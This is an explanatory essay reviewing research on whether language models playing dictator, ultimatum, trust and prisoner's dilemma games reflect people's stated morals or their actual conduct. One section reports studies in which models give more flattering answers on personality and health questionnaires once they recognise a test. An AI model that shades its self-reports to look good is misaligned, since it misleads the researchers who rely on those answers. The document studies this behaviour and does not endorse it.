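# Whether language models mirror professed human morality or actual human conduct

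## What people profess, what they do, and how games measure it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from an enormous body of human writing. Over the past few years, economists and psychologists have begun testing these models with experiments originally designed for people. Some want to know how a model treats the interests of others. Others hope to use models in place of volunteers, who cost more and take longer to recruit. Both groups need a human standard for comparison, and in moral matters there are at least two, because what people say about sharing, honesty or harm often differs from what they do.

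Suppose an experimenter gives Anna ten one-dollar bills and tells her that a stranger in the next room has received nothing. Anna can give the stranger as many bills as she likes. The stranger has no say and will never learn her name. A week earlier, Anna wrote on a questionnaire that the right thing to do in such a case is to split the money evenly. She now gives the stranger two bills and keeps eight.

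Anna is fictional but realistic. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) reported that people judged an even split the most appropriate choice in every version of this game it examined. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled a quarter-century of experiments and found that players gave away about 28% of the money on average. A language model given the same instructions might name the $5 that people endorse, the $2 or $3 that they tend to give, or a figure close to neither. The question is which of these it does, and whether it does the same across different games and moral problems.

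### Professed morality, conduct and norms

Professed morality is what people say is right, or say they would do, when nothing depends on the answer. Conduct is what people do when the choice has real consequences for themselves or others. Anna's questionnaire records her professed morality, and her envelope records her conduct. If a person only imagines having $10 and says how she would divide it, her choice is hypothetical and counts as professed morality, even if she is sincere.

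An injunctive norm is a group's shared belief about what people ought to do, and a descriptive norm is its shared belief about what people usually do. Most drivers agree that people ought to keep to the speed limit, and most also know that motorway traffic tends to exceed it. Because a descriptive norm is a belief, it can be wrong about actual conduct. For example, people may think their neighbours are more or less selfish than they are.

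Krupka and Weber found a way to measure injunctive norms that does not rely on people volunteering flattering opinions. They described a dictator game to respondents, listed every possible action, and asked for a rating of each on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Respondents earned money for matching the ratings that other respondents gave, so it paid them to report the common view and keep their private one to themselves. The two economists then used the ratings to predict what a separate group of people would do with real money. Their model gives each action *a* a value

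u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money the player keeps, V is the worth of that money to her, N(a) is the action's rated appropriateness on a scale from −1 to 1, and γ is the weight she puts on behaving appropriately. A player with γ = 0 takes the money every time. As γ rises she gives up more of it. Across the experiments they looked at, Krupka and Weber estimated that people would forgo roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than something socially inappropriate.

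On this account, Anna need not be a hypocrite. She can believe that an even split is best, and care about that, yet value keeping the fourth and fifth dollars more than the added propriety of giving them away. Conduct can also change while the professed ideal stays the same. Small changes to the list of options alter how bad the other choices look, and how much people give changes too, even though an even split remains the most approved action throughout. Krupka and Weber's raters and players were different people, so their results show a gap between a population's standard and its behaviour, but not how many individuals break a rule that they themselves endorse.

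Asking people what is morally right before they act can narrow the gap between what they profess and what they do. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an experiment in which researchers gave American participants 20 cents each and let them donate any part of it to a partner. Participants who went straight to the decision gave 21.2% on average. Those who first had to say what they thought was morally right, or what they thought their society considered right, gave 30.6% on average, which is still well short of an even split. Similarly, a prompt that mentions fairness before asking a language model for a decision may not measure the same thing as a prompt that only asks for the decision.

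### The games

Economists like to measure conduct with games because choices about real money can be recorded as numbers, and because it is easy to work out what a purely selfish player would do. Such a player cares only about her own money and expects everyone else to do the same.

In the **dictator game**, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with another player, who has to accept the result. With $10, a dictator might give $2 and keep $8, while a selfish one would give nothing.

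Real dictators are more generous than that, but unevenly so. *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015), a review of research on age and decision making, cites Engel's analysis of 129 experiments, in which 36% of dictators gave nothing and the other 64% gave about 43% on average. Together, these figures imply an overall average of roughly 27%, close to Engel's mean. The familiar 28% is therefore largely a blend of people who keep everything and people who give something near half, and few dictators need to give 28% to produce that average.

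The same bunching appears in a more recent and much broader sample. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) analysed games played by 7,236 adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender and income. The organisers paid each participant for one game, picked at random at the end. In the dictator game 51% of participants gave exactly half, 9% gave nothing and 8% gave everything. The mean was 43%, well above Engel's 28%. The difference may partly reflect who played. Lim and Yu note that students made up 94.7% of the dictators in Engel's data, and that giving nothing became rarer with age. The gap between what people endorse and what they do looks much smaller in the newer sample than in Engel's, so how closely a model that always gives half seems to match human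 conduct depends on which sample a researcher uses.

Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust, with one important exception. Some experiments let the dictator take money from the other player as well as give it. Engel had reported that this option had no significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it reduces giving.

In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers part of $10 to a responder, who can veto the split. If the responder accepts an offer of $4, the proposer keeps $6. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept even one cent, and a selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount the rules allow.

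People don't behave this way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Most rejected offers are low. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarises the earlier literature as showing that responders often reject offers below 20%. The pattern weakens but does not disappear when the sums are very large. In an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India, where the highest stake was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages, proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, and responders became less willing to reject low offers.

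An offer of $4 is therefore ambiguous. The proposer may think it fair, or may fear that the other player would refuse $2. Researchers separate the two motives by comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. People typically offer more when refusal is possible. The dictator game is better for comparing what people say with what they do. In the ultimatum game, self-interest and fairness both favour a respectable offer, so a model that offers 40% or 50% could be repeating a moral ideal, copying ordinary behaviour, or playing the game competently.

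The **trust game** adds a chance for both players to gain. In the classic version, each player starts with $10. The investor sends some amount x to the trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee then returns any amount y. The investor ends with 10 − x + y dollars and the trustee with 10 + 3x − y. If the investor sends $5, the trustee receives $15 on top of her own $10, and if she returns $8, the investor finishes with $13 and the trustee with $17. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor who expects this sends nothing. Both then end with $10, although sending everything would have raised their joint total from $20 to $40.

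The standard averages come from *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Investors sent 50% of their money, and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. In many of these replications the trustee started with no money, so an investor who sent $5, which was tripled to $15, would get back $5.55 at the average rate and roughly break even. Johnson and Mislin also found that investors' behaviour depended on whether payment was random and whether the other player was simulated, and that trustworthiness differed for some groups, including students. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes two experiments in which investors sent only 29% and 38%, and on average got back less than they had sent.

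What the amount sent really measures is a matter of some dispute. It is partly a bet on the trustee's honesty and partly plain generosity. Kovacs and colleagues, whose participants played both games, found that giving in the dictator game accounted for about 12.5% of the variation in the amounts people sent as investors, while the return they expected accounted for about 6.6%. The same data allow a direct comparison of words and actions within the same people. In every country but Luxembourg, participants also answered the standard survey question on whether most people can be trusted. Their answers correlated with the money they sent at only 0.13. Kovacs and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the survey and the game capture related dispositions, which may be right, but a correlation of that size means that the survey answer accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the amount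 sent. (The survey question is about other people's trustworthiness rather than one's own duties, so it is only a cousin of professed morality.)

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If we turn Lim and Yu's ranking of the outcomes into dollars, two cooperators get $3 each and two defectors get $2 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets $1 and the defector gets $4. In a one-shot game, where the players meet only once, a selfish player defects whatever she expects the other to do, because $4 beats $3 if the other cooperates and $2 beats $1 if the other defects. Two selfish players therefore get $2 each when they could have had $3. According to Lim and Yu, there is overwhelming evidence that people nonetheless cooperate in experiments.

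Repeating a game can give a selfish player reason to cooperate when the end is uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in it because the partner cannot retaliate, and then has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects in every round after it. Steady cooperation then earns an expected 3/(1 − δ) dollars. Defecting at once earns $4 now and $2 in each later round, for an expected 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ) dollars. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting whenever δ is one half or more. With a three-in-four chance of another round, cooperating earns $12 and defecting earns $10. Cooperation in a long repeated game is therefore weak evidence of moral concern in a person or a model, because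 a clever egoist would cooperate too.

### How a language model takes part

Developers make a language model in two stages. First they train a neural network on a vast quantity of web pages, books and other text to predict the next token, a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. The result is a base model, which only continues text. It tends to continue the opening of a sermon on charity in the manner of sermons, and to follow rows of data from a dictator experiment with more rows like them. Human writing contains plenty of both moral teaching and records of behavior, so we can't know in advance whether a model trained on it will reflect what people profess or what they do.

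The second stage is post-training, which produces the chatbots that the public uses. Developers train the base model further on examples of good replies to instructions and on human raters' choices between replies. They also train models that reason at length before answering on problems whose solutions a program can check. Raters may well favour the reply that sounds more decent, so this stage is an obvious possible cause if a model turns out more generous than people are.

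To have such a model play a game, a researcher sends it the rules as text. The message usually describes the sum of money and the other player, and asks for an amount. A system prompt, which gives standing instructions for the whole exchange, may come before this message. It can be empty, tell the model to be a helpful assistant, or contain a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a person of a certain age, background or character. Because the money exists only in the text, the model's decision looks more like a hypothetical choice, even when the human figures come from games people played for real money.

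The model's answer to the same question can vary. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives the answer "5" a probability of 80% and the answer "2" a probability of 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "5" comes up about 94% of the time, and at 2, it comes up 67% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely answer approaches 100%.

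Researchers therefore ask the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and study the distribution of replies. Polachek and colleagues, who tested ten models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, adapted the instructions used in the Indian villages and asked each model to reply with only a number. They combined two games, two levels of starting wealth and five stakes, and ran each of the 20 combinations 150 times at the model's default temperature, for 3,000 replies per model. The 150 replies to each combination are draws from a single system rather than answers from 150 participants, and how much they vary depends partly on the temperature setting, which has no human counterpart.

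The wording of the final question determines whether a reply is evidence of the model's own choice or of its prediction about people. "You have $10. How much do you give?" elicits a choice, while "How much do people give in this game?" elicits a prediction. A researcher can also get a prediction without asking for one, by showing the model a real participant's situation and measuring the probability it assigns to that participant's choice. Some prompts fall in between. One version of Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum instructions added a sentence telling the model to imitate human behaviour, which calls for a choice and a prediction at once. A model might predict correctly that a third of dictators in the classic experiments kept everything, and still give away $5 whenever the money is its own.

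## The view that models repeat what people profess

One reason to expect a language model to echo people's stated morals is that people write selectively about their conduct. Somebody who returns a lost wallet may post about it, and a local newspaper may run the story, but somebody who keeps the cash usually tells nobody. Sermons, advice columns, etiquette guides and arguments on internet forums are mostly about what people ought to do, and when writers describe their own behaviour they tend to justify it. Anna's questionnaire is the kind of thing that ends up as text, but the two dollars in her envelope would go unrecorded unless an economist was counting them.

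If most passages about sharing money with a stranger recommend fairness or praise it, a base model trained on them should give "half" a high probability in a new passage of that kind. Post-training plausibly also makes fair answers more likely. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a question about dividing $10, one that keeps everything and one that gives away $5. She has no money at stake and judges only how the replies read, so she will probably prefer the second. She may do so even if she would keep $8 herself.

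If this view is right, a model's choices should match what people say is right, so the model should be kinder on average than people are when they play for money. This is easy to check but is weak evidence for the view, because a model could be kinder for many reasons. A stricter test is whether the model's most common choice is the one people approve of most, and whether it avoids what people condemn but often do.

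### How models play

An early result fits this view. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, play the dictator game and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and compared its choices with those of people in laboratory experiments. GPT-3.5 was fairer than people in the dictator game and cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. Brookins and DeBacker ran the model in June 2023, so these figures are dated. A more important detail than the averages, noted in the review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), is that GPT-3.5 never kept the whole sum in the dictator game, although there are always some people who do.

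The gap in cooperation persisted in the next generation of models. Xie and colleagues (2024) had five flagship chatbots from mid-2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play a set of economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chatbots cooperated between 60% and 100% of the time, compared with about 45% for people. But the human figure measures conduct, and without a matching measure of how much people approve of cooperating, the result shows only that the chatbots cooperated more than people did.

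Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, worried that such results depend on the exact prompt. They wrote ten neutral wordings of the dictator instructions by hand and gave each one ten times to eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They then varied the system prompt, the amount of money and the unit, one at a time, with eight versions of each. The system prompts ranged from an empty one to long ones written for commercial chatbots, and the units included litres of water and kilograms of rice. Each model answered freely and then converted its answer into numbers. The conversion is a weak point because a model could misread its own reply.

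An even split was the central choice for most of the models, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku almost always split the money evenly. When other models didn't, they mostly gave more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, but Qwen 2.5 7B tended to keep more for itself. The eight models date from late 2023 to spring 2025, and several are small, so the results may not hold for the flagship models of 2026.

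The system prompts also had some effect. Short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little, but the long prompt written for DeepSeek's chatbot made DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini more generous. Grok's prompt did the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. These results could support the argument about raters, because a model reminded at length that it is a commercial assistant might behave more like one, but Claude's long prompt had no such effect. Some of the variation also has nothing to do with morals. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

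The possible explanations Einwiller and colleagues give include models falling back on fairness as a "safe or normative answer" and models lacking self-interest. A lack of self-interest would produce generosity without any moral teaching, because a model can't spend $10. But it doesn't explain why the gifts cluster at exactly $5, since a player who didn't care how much it kept might as well give $3 or $9. A fairness rule learned from text is a natural candidate, and so is the wording of the prompts. At least one of the ten prompts told the model to decide how to "distribute" the money between itself and a participant, and half is the obvious answer to that request.

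### What people rate as appropriate

To show that models repeat what people profess, and are not merely nice, researchers need to know what people profess about the same game. Krupka and Weber designed a method to measure this, which pays raters to match each other's judgments. The rating task is a game with many possible solutions. If everyone expected everyone else to call greed appropriate, each rater would earn most by calling it appropriate too. Raters aren't paid more for any particular answer in itself, so they have to rely on what they think everybody knows, which in a moral matter is the shared norm.

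Researchers score every available action by coding the four possible answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and taking the average, so a score above zero means that raters lean towards approval. This is more useful than a single rule such as "split evenly", because it also shows how bad it is to give $3 and whether $7 is better or worse than $4. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and third parties with nothing at stake. They found that the norms were stable across all three, which suggests that people don't rate actions to suit their own role.

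Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used the method to ask whether people hold a machine to the same standard. In September 2025 they showed 1,153 British adults, representative of the population, the 11 ways of giving away whole pounds out of £10. About half of the participants rated the choices of a human dictator. The others read that a person had delegated the decision to a large language model, and rated the model's choices. The instructions defined appropriate behaviour as what most people agree is the "correct" or "ethical" thing to do, and inappropriate behaviour as the kind that might make someone angry. (Matching the commonest answer could earn participants 50p, but the instructions also asked them to answer truthfully from their own opinions, so the ratings may mix private views with guesses about the common one.)

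The table shows the average ratings. The human dictator column comes from Niszczota and Antoniou's regression estimates, and the model column is the human column plus the differences they estimated.

| Given to the other player | Rating if a person decides | Rating if a language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| £1 | −0.62 | −0.75 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| £3 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
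| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| £7 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| £9 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

People rated the even split highest for both a person and a model. They judged the model more harshly for most of the choices, including every one that left the other player with less than half. They rated giving £4 as mildly acceptable for a person and roughly neutral for a model.

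At a default stake of $10, most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested chose an equal split most often, which is also the choice that people rate highest. We'd expect this if models repeat what people profess. On some evidence, we'd also expect it if they copy conduct, because 51% of the dictators in Kovacs and colleagues' six-country sample gave exactly half. We can't use a model's most common choice to decide between the two explanations when people do what they approve of.

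Departures from the even split are more informative. The mean gift in the six-country sample was 43%, which implies that people who departed from an even split kept more than half on average. Most of Einwiller and colleagues' models tended to give more than half when they departed from it. In Engel's collection of experiments, 36% of dictators gave nothing, the choice that people rate worst, while GPT-3.5 never did. This absence is better evidence than the match at £5, although giving nothing was much rarer in the newer human sample.

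### Flattering answers to questionnaires

People present themselves favourably on questionnaires, a habit psychologists call social desirability bias. If models have learned to say what meets with approval, they should show a similar bias outside games. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested this with a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People generally prefer to score low on neuroticism and high on the rest. The researchers varied how many questions they put in one prompt, expecting that a model could recognise a personality test more easily from a batch of questions than from a single one.

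GPT-4 gave more flattering answers to a personality test when each prompt contained more questions. When the number of questions per prompt rose from one to 20, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people, which is very large. Going from one question to ten produced a shift of 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as asking it five questions at once.

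Another possible explanation is that models tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content. Salecha and colleagues tested this by rewording every item in the negative, so that agreeing would make the model look worse. GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54, so the tendency to agree may account for part of the effect, but not all of it.

These models are old, but newer ones still describe themselves flatteringly. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports an average agreeableness of 4.27 for GPT-5, against 3.66 for people, and an average conscientiousness of 4.69, against 3.55. GPT-5 scored slightly below people on extraversion. The human averages are also self-reports, so GPT-5 describes itself as more agreeable and conscientious than people describe themselves. If models repeat professed morality here,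 they repeat people's ideals rather than their self-descriptions.

The pattern is less clear in health questionnaires. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, told four models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, to answer as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the models reported better health or habits when they were given all the questions together than when they were given them one at a time. But even with the questions together, the answers could suggest unusually high anxiety. GPT-4o's anxiety score fell from 13.0 to 7.6 out of 21, still well above the general population's average of about 3. O'Malley also notes that a longer prompt might shift answers for reasons unrelated to approval, and that a model given an isolated question may just choose an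 answer near the middle of the scale. The second explanation could also apply to Salecha and colleagues' results, since GPT-4's answers to single questions were mostly close to 3 out of 5.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, used a method in which participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and judge, for example, whether they would hire the person or invite them to view a flat. Several details vary at once, so participants find it hard to tell which one the researchers care about, and they reveal more prejudice than when asked directly. German participants placed Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries at a greater social distance. Some of the 11 models, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 3 families, did the reverse and rated people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine.

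The disguise that works on people evidently did not work on the models. Weeber and colleagues found that the effect was particularly strong in instruction-tuned models and suspect that post-training causes it, which fits the argument about raters. They also found that bias against marginalised groups persisted in tests that mentioned the groups less explicitly, which suggests that the models had learned both the prejudice and to avoid expressing it.

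### Crimes, confessions and excessive generosity

One objection to the claim that text mostly records ideals is that text also describes a lot of bad behavior. Newspapers report fraud and murder, people confess to affairs and petty theft on anonymous forums, novelists describe selfishness, and economists publish data on how much money people keep in dictator games. Horton, Filippas and Manning, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same training process. They argue that it makes models "implicit computational models of humans", which economists can give money and preferences and then observe. They report results qualitatively similar to those of several experiments on people.

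A defender can reply that records of bad conduct usually include a judgment of it. Court reports describe fraud as a crime, and people who confess usually admit that they did wrong. A model could learn from such texts both how often people cheat and that cheating is wrong, then use the first when asked for a prediction and the second when asked for its own choice. Weeber and colleagues' results make this division plausible. But if the text contains plenty of evidence about conduct, the scarcity of written selfishness can't explain much by itself, and the defender has to appeal to post-training or to the way a prompt asks for a choice. The argument is then about what models choose, and doesn't imply that they are ignorant of what people do.

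Models that give away more than half pose a different problem. People rate the even split as most appropriate, so a model that gives $7 gives more than the norm calls for. In Krupka and Weber's formula, a player weighs money against appropriateness, and giving $7 is worse than giving $5 on both.

The ratings suggest a partial answer, because people disapprove of stinginess far more than of excess. In the table, giving £7 scores 0.37 for a human dictator and giving £3 scores −0.15. Krupka and Weber estimated their formula with a logit model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Using the ratings for a human dictator, a player that placed no value on money and an illustrative weight of 5 on appropriateness would give exactly half about 62% of the time, more than half 34% of the time and less than half 4% of the time. A larger weight would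 concentrate the choices on the even split and a smaller one would spread them out, but at any positive weight the player would give more than half more often than less than half. Einwiller and colleagues' data roughly follow this pattern, except for Qwen 2.5 7B.

But the most common choice is half at every weight. Gemini 2.0 Flash's central choice became much more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums. In *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) likewise found that some models offer more than 50% even when the other player can refuse.

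Models that give most of the money away do not seem to be following a separate norm that people hold for machines, which have no use for money. Niszczota and Antoniou's data contain a hint of such a norm, since nearly twice as many people gave the top rating to handing over the entire £10 when the dictator was a language model. But the average rating for doing so was still only 0.20, far below the 0.58 for an even split. In a second experiment, on the ultimatum game with 1,505 American adults, people found it more acceptable to reject an offer of $6 or more when it came from a language model acting for someone else than when it came from a person. They seem to mind when a machine is very generous with its owner's money.

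## The view that models reproduce what people do

Predicting text well is hard without learning how people behave. Suppose a man in a story is selling his car, and a stranger offers him a tenth of the asking price. To predict the next sentence, a model has to know that sellers usually refuse such offers and that some get angry. Nobody in the story is giving a moral lesson. People who hold this view think that training on a vast number of such passages teaches a model about conduct as well as morals, and that researchers can draw out what it has learned about conduct with the right instructions.

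Horton and colleagues, who proposed using language models as simulated economic agents in 2023 and revised their paper in February 2026, think models learn how people behave from two kinds of text. Published social science describes what people did in experiments, while news, reviews, social media and books show people haggling, shopping and arguing without a theory to explain it. Even scripture records conduct that falls short of its ideals, and they quote a proverb about a buyer who complains that the goods are bad, then leaves and boasts about his purchase.

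The way developers train a base model supports part of this argument. If the model gave a probability of q to the token that actually comes next, it incurs a penalty of −ln q, and training adjusts the model to make these penalties small. Suppose that passages of a certain kind end with a dictator keeping everything a fraction p of the time, and that the model gives this ending a probability of q. Treating the ending as a single token, the average penalty is

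−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.36, the share of dictators in Engel's data who gave nothing, a model that gives the selfish ending a probability of 36% incurs an average penalty of 0.65. A model that gives it only 5% incurs 1.11.

A base model predicts its training text less accurately if it makes people out to be nicer than they are in that text. But people may not behave selfishly as often in the text as they do in life. Horton and colleagues accept that peer review, people's choices about what to post and developers' choices about what to include all filter the text. Post-training also changes the goal by rewarding more than accurate prediction. Horton and colleagues see this as useful because a model that follows instructions will also follow an instruction to be selfish.

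### Simulated economic agents

Horton and colleagues call their simulated agent *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational and usually selfish person of economic theory. They tested it on six dictator games from a 2002 study of human players by the economists Charness and Rabin. The dictator chooses between two fixed splits. In one game, she can take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave 700. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model played each game 100 times. Without further instructions, their choices were quite different from people's. Llama 3 70B seemed more selfish, and the other three tended to choose the split with the larger total.

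The researchers then gave the models one of three personas, which cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. The models followed these instructions almost perfectly. The researchers then looked for the mixture of personas that came closest to the human choices. For GPT-4o, it was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. They tested each model's mixture on a new set of games from the same study, in which the other player also makes a choice. Measured against the share of people who chose each option, the average squared error was 0.182 for models without personas and 0.094 for the mixtures.

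The mixtures did better on games that the researchers had not used to choose them, which is evidence for the approach. But if we take square roots, the typical error only fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still large. The researchers got the proportion of selfish agents, roughly half, by fitting the mixture to the choices of Charness and Rabin's participants. (Centaur takes this further, because the model itself was trained on human choices.) The models contributed the ability to act out a motive once somebody had described it. All three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the simulations.

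### A Turing test for games

Mei and colleagues (2024) compared individual chatbot responses in several games with individual responses to the same game from a very large set of human players. They called this a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a judge should try to tell a machine from a person by their answers. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, passed in most of the games, and that its answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire were statistically indistinguishable from people's.

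The model failed in the trust game, where it was more trusting and generous than people typically are. It consistently avoided purely selfish choices, such as giving $0, which people often made. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated more than the median person did.

This kind of test is easier to pass than it sounds. In Kovacs and colleagues' six-country sample, 51% of dictators gave exactly half. If a model always gave half, its answer would match a randomly chosen person's 51% of the time. The other 49% of the time, a judge who picked whichever answer is more common among people would take the model for the human. The model would never lose, although it would never keep everything, as 9% of people did. Passing means that a person might well have given each of GPT-4's answers. An answer that people approve of can easily meet that standard too.

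### Whether models trust as people do

In 2024, another team, led by Chengxing Xie, studied trust more closely. They gave each model 53 personas, with details such as name, gender and address, and found that the resulting agents generally trusted the other player. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, report that GPT-4 sent a median of 70% of its money with these personas. Investors in Johnson and Mislin's collection of human experiments sent 50% on average.

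Ou and colleagues ran trust games without such detailed personas, using the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points, and the investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. When the players met only once, all three models sent about half on average, which was not significantly different from what women had sent in the same game in an earlier laboratory experiment. But as trustees, the models returned 23% to 32% of their points, compared with 17% for the women.

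The match between the amounts that models and people send is weak evidence that the models learned this behavior from human conduct. Half is the middle of the scale and an obvious compromise between trust and caution, so an investor that knew nothing about people could easily send half.

A better test is whether models react to a partner as people do. In games of six rounds, the women rewarded generosity, sending about 14 percentage points more in the next round for every additional 10 points the trustee returned. The corresponding change was close to zero for ChatGPT-4 and Bard, and Claude sent about 2 points less. However, Ou and colleagues had each model play both sides of five games per request, which is more like writing a script for two players than playing with a stranger.

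The researchers also tested whether simple instructions could produce more realistic behaviour. They classed the women as selfish or unselfish by how much they had given in a separate dictator game. In the one-shot trust game, the selfish women returned 18% and the unselfish women 20%. When told to be selfish, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7% and Bard 17%. When told to be unselfish, the models returned between 37% and 50%. The instructions exaggerated the difference between selfish and unselfish people, which was only two percentage points among the women. The human sample was small, though, with 82 women from a study of the effects of testosterone, and each group contained about 30% of them.

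In *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, Plebe (2026) gave 19 models, none newer than 2025, a questionnaire with items such as "It is easy for me to trust others". Most of the models described themselves as about as trusting as people do, or slightly more so. Plebe then had them role-play running a school, a farm or the response to a fire, and decide whether to give each task to a particular team member. Llama 2 7B had the lowest questionnaire score but handed over the task 74% of the time, more often than any other model. Qwen2.5 7B had one of the highest scores but handed it over 24% of the time.

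No people took part in Plebe's simulation, so we don't know how often they would have handed over the task. Eleven of the 19 models did so between 46% and 56% of the time, but the rates of the other eight ranged from 10% to 74%, so the models can't all be close to the human rate. If training on human text were enough to reproduce human conduct, we'd expect the models to agree more.

### Cooperation across 121 games

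Cera Palatsi and colleagues make a much bolder claim. They repeated an experiment that Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had run at a games festival in Barcelona in 2014, where more than 500 visitors played for lottery tickets. In each game, two players chose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators got 10 points each and two defectors got 5 each. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got S points (ranging from 0 to 10) and the defector got T points (ranging from 5 to 15).

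The 11 possible values of S and 11 of T make 121 different games, and 25 of them are prisoner's dilemmas, with T above 10 and S below 5. In some of the others, cooperating is the selfish choice. If S is 8 and T is 7, a player gets 10 or 8 points for cooperating, depending on what the other player does, and 7 or 5 for defecting.

The researchers tested three small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which played each game 20 times without a persona. The models tended to treat the games as contests, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that only a player's own points mattered, and replaced the lottery tickets with euros. Llama's choices looked almost random when it had to answer with a single letter, so the researchers asked for long answers, told the models to compare the outcomes step by step, and used Qwen to reject replies with faulty logic.

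The table compares the models with people and with the Nash equilibrium, the game-theoretic prediction for players who care only about their own points. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared difference that Cera Palatsi and colleagues report.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across games | Typical error per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
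| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

Llama came closest to people and cooperated slightly less than they did, which is some evidence against the view that models repeat moral ideals. Its pattern across the games was also similar, with both Llama and people cooperating most in games where S was at least as large as T. A model is much less likely to match this pattern by chance than to match a single average.

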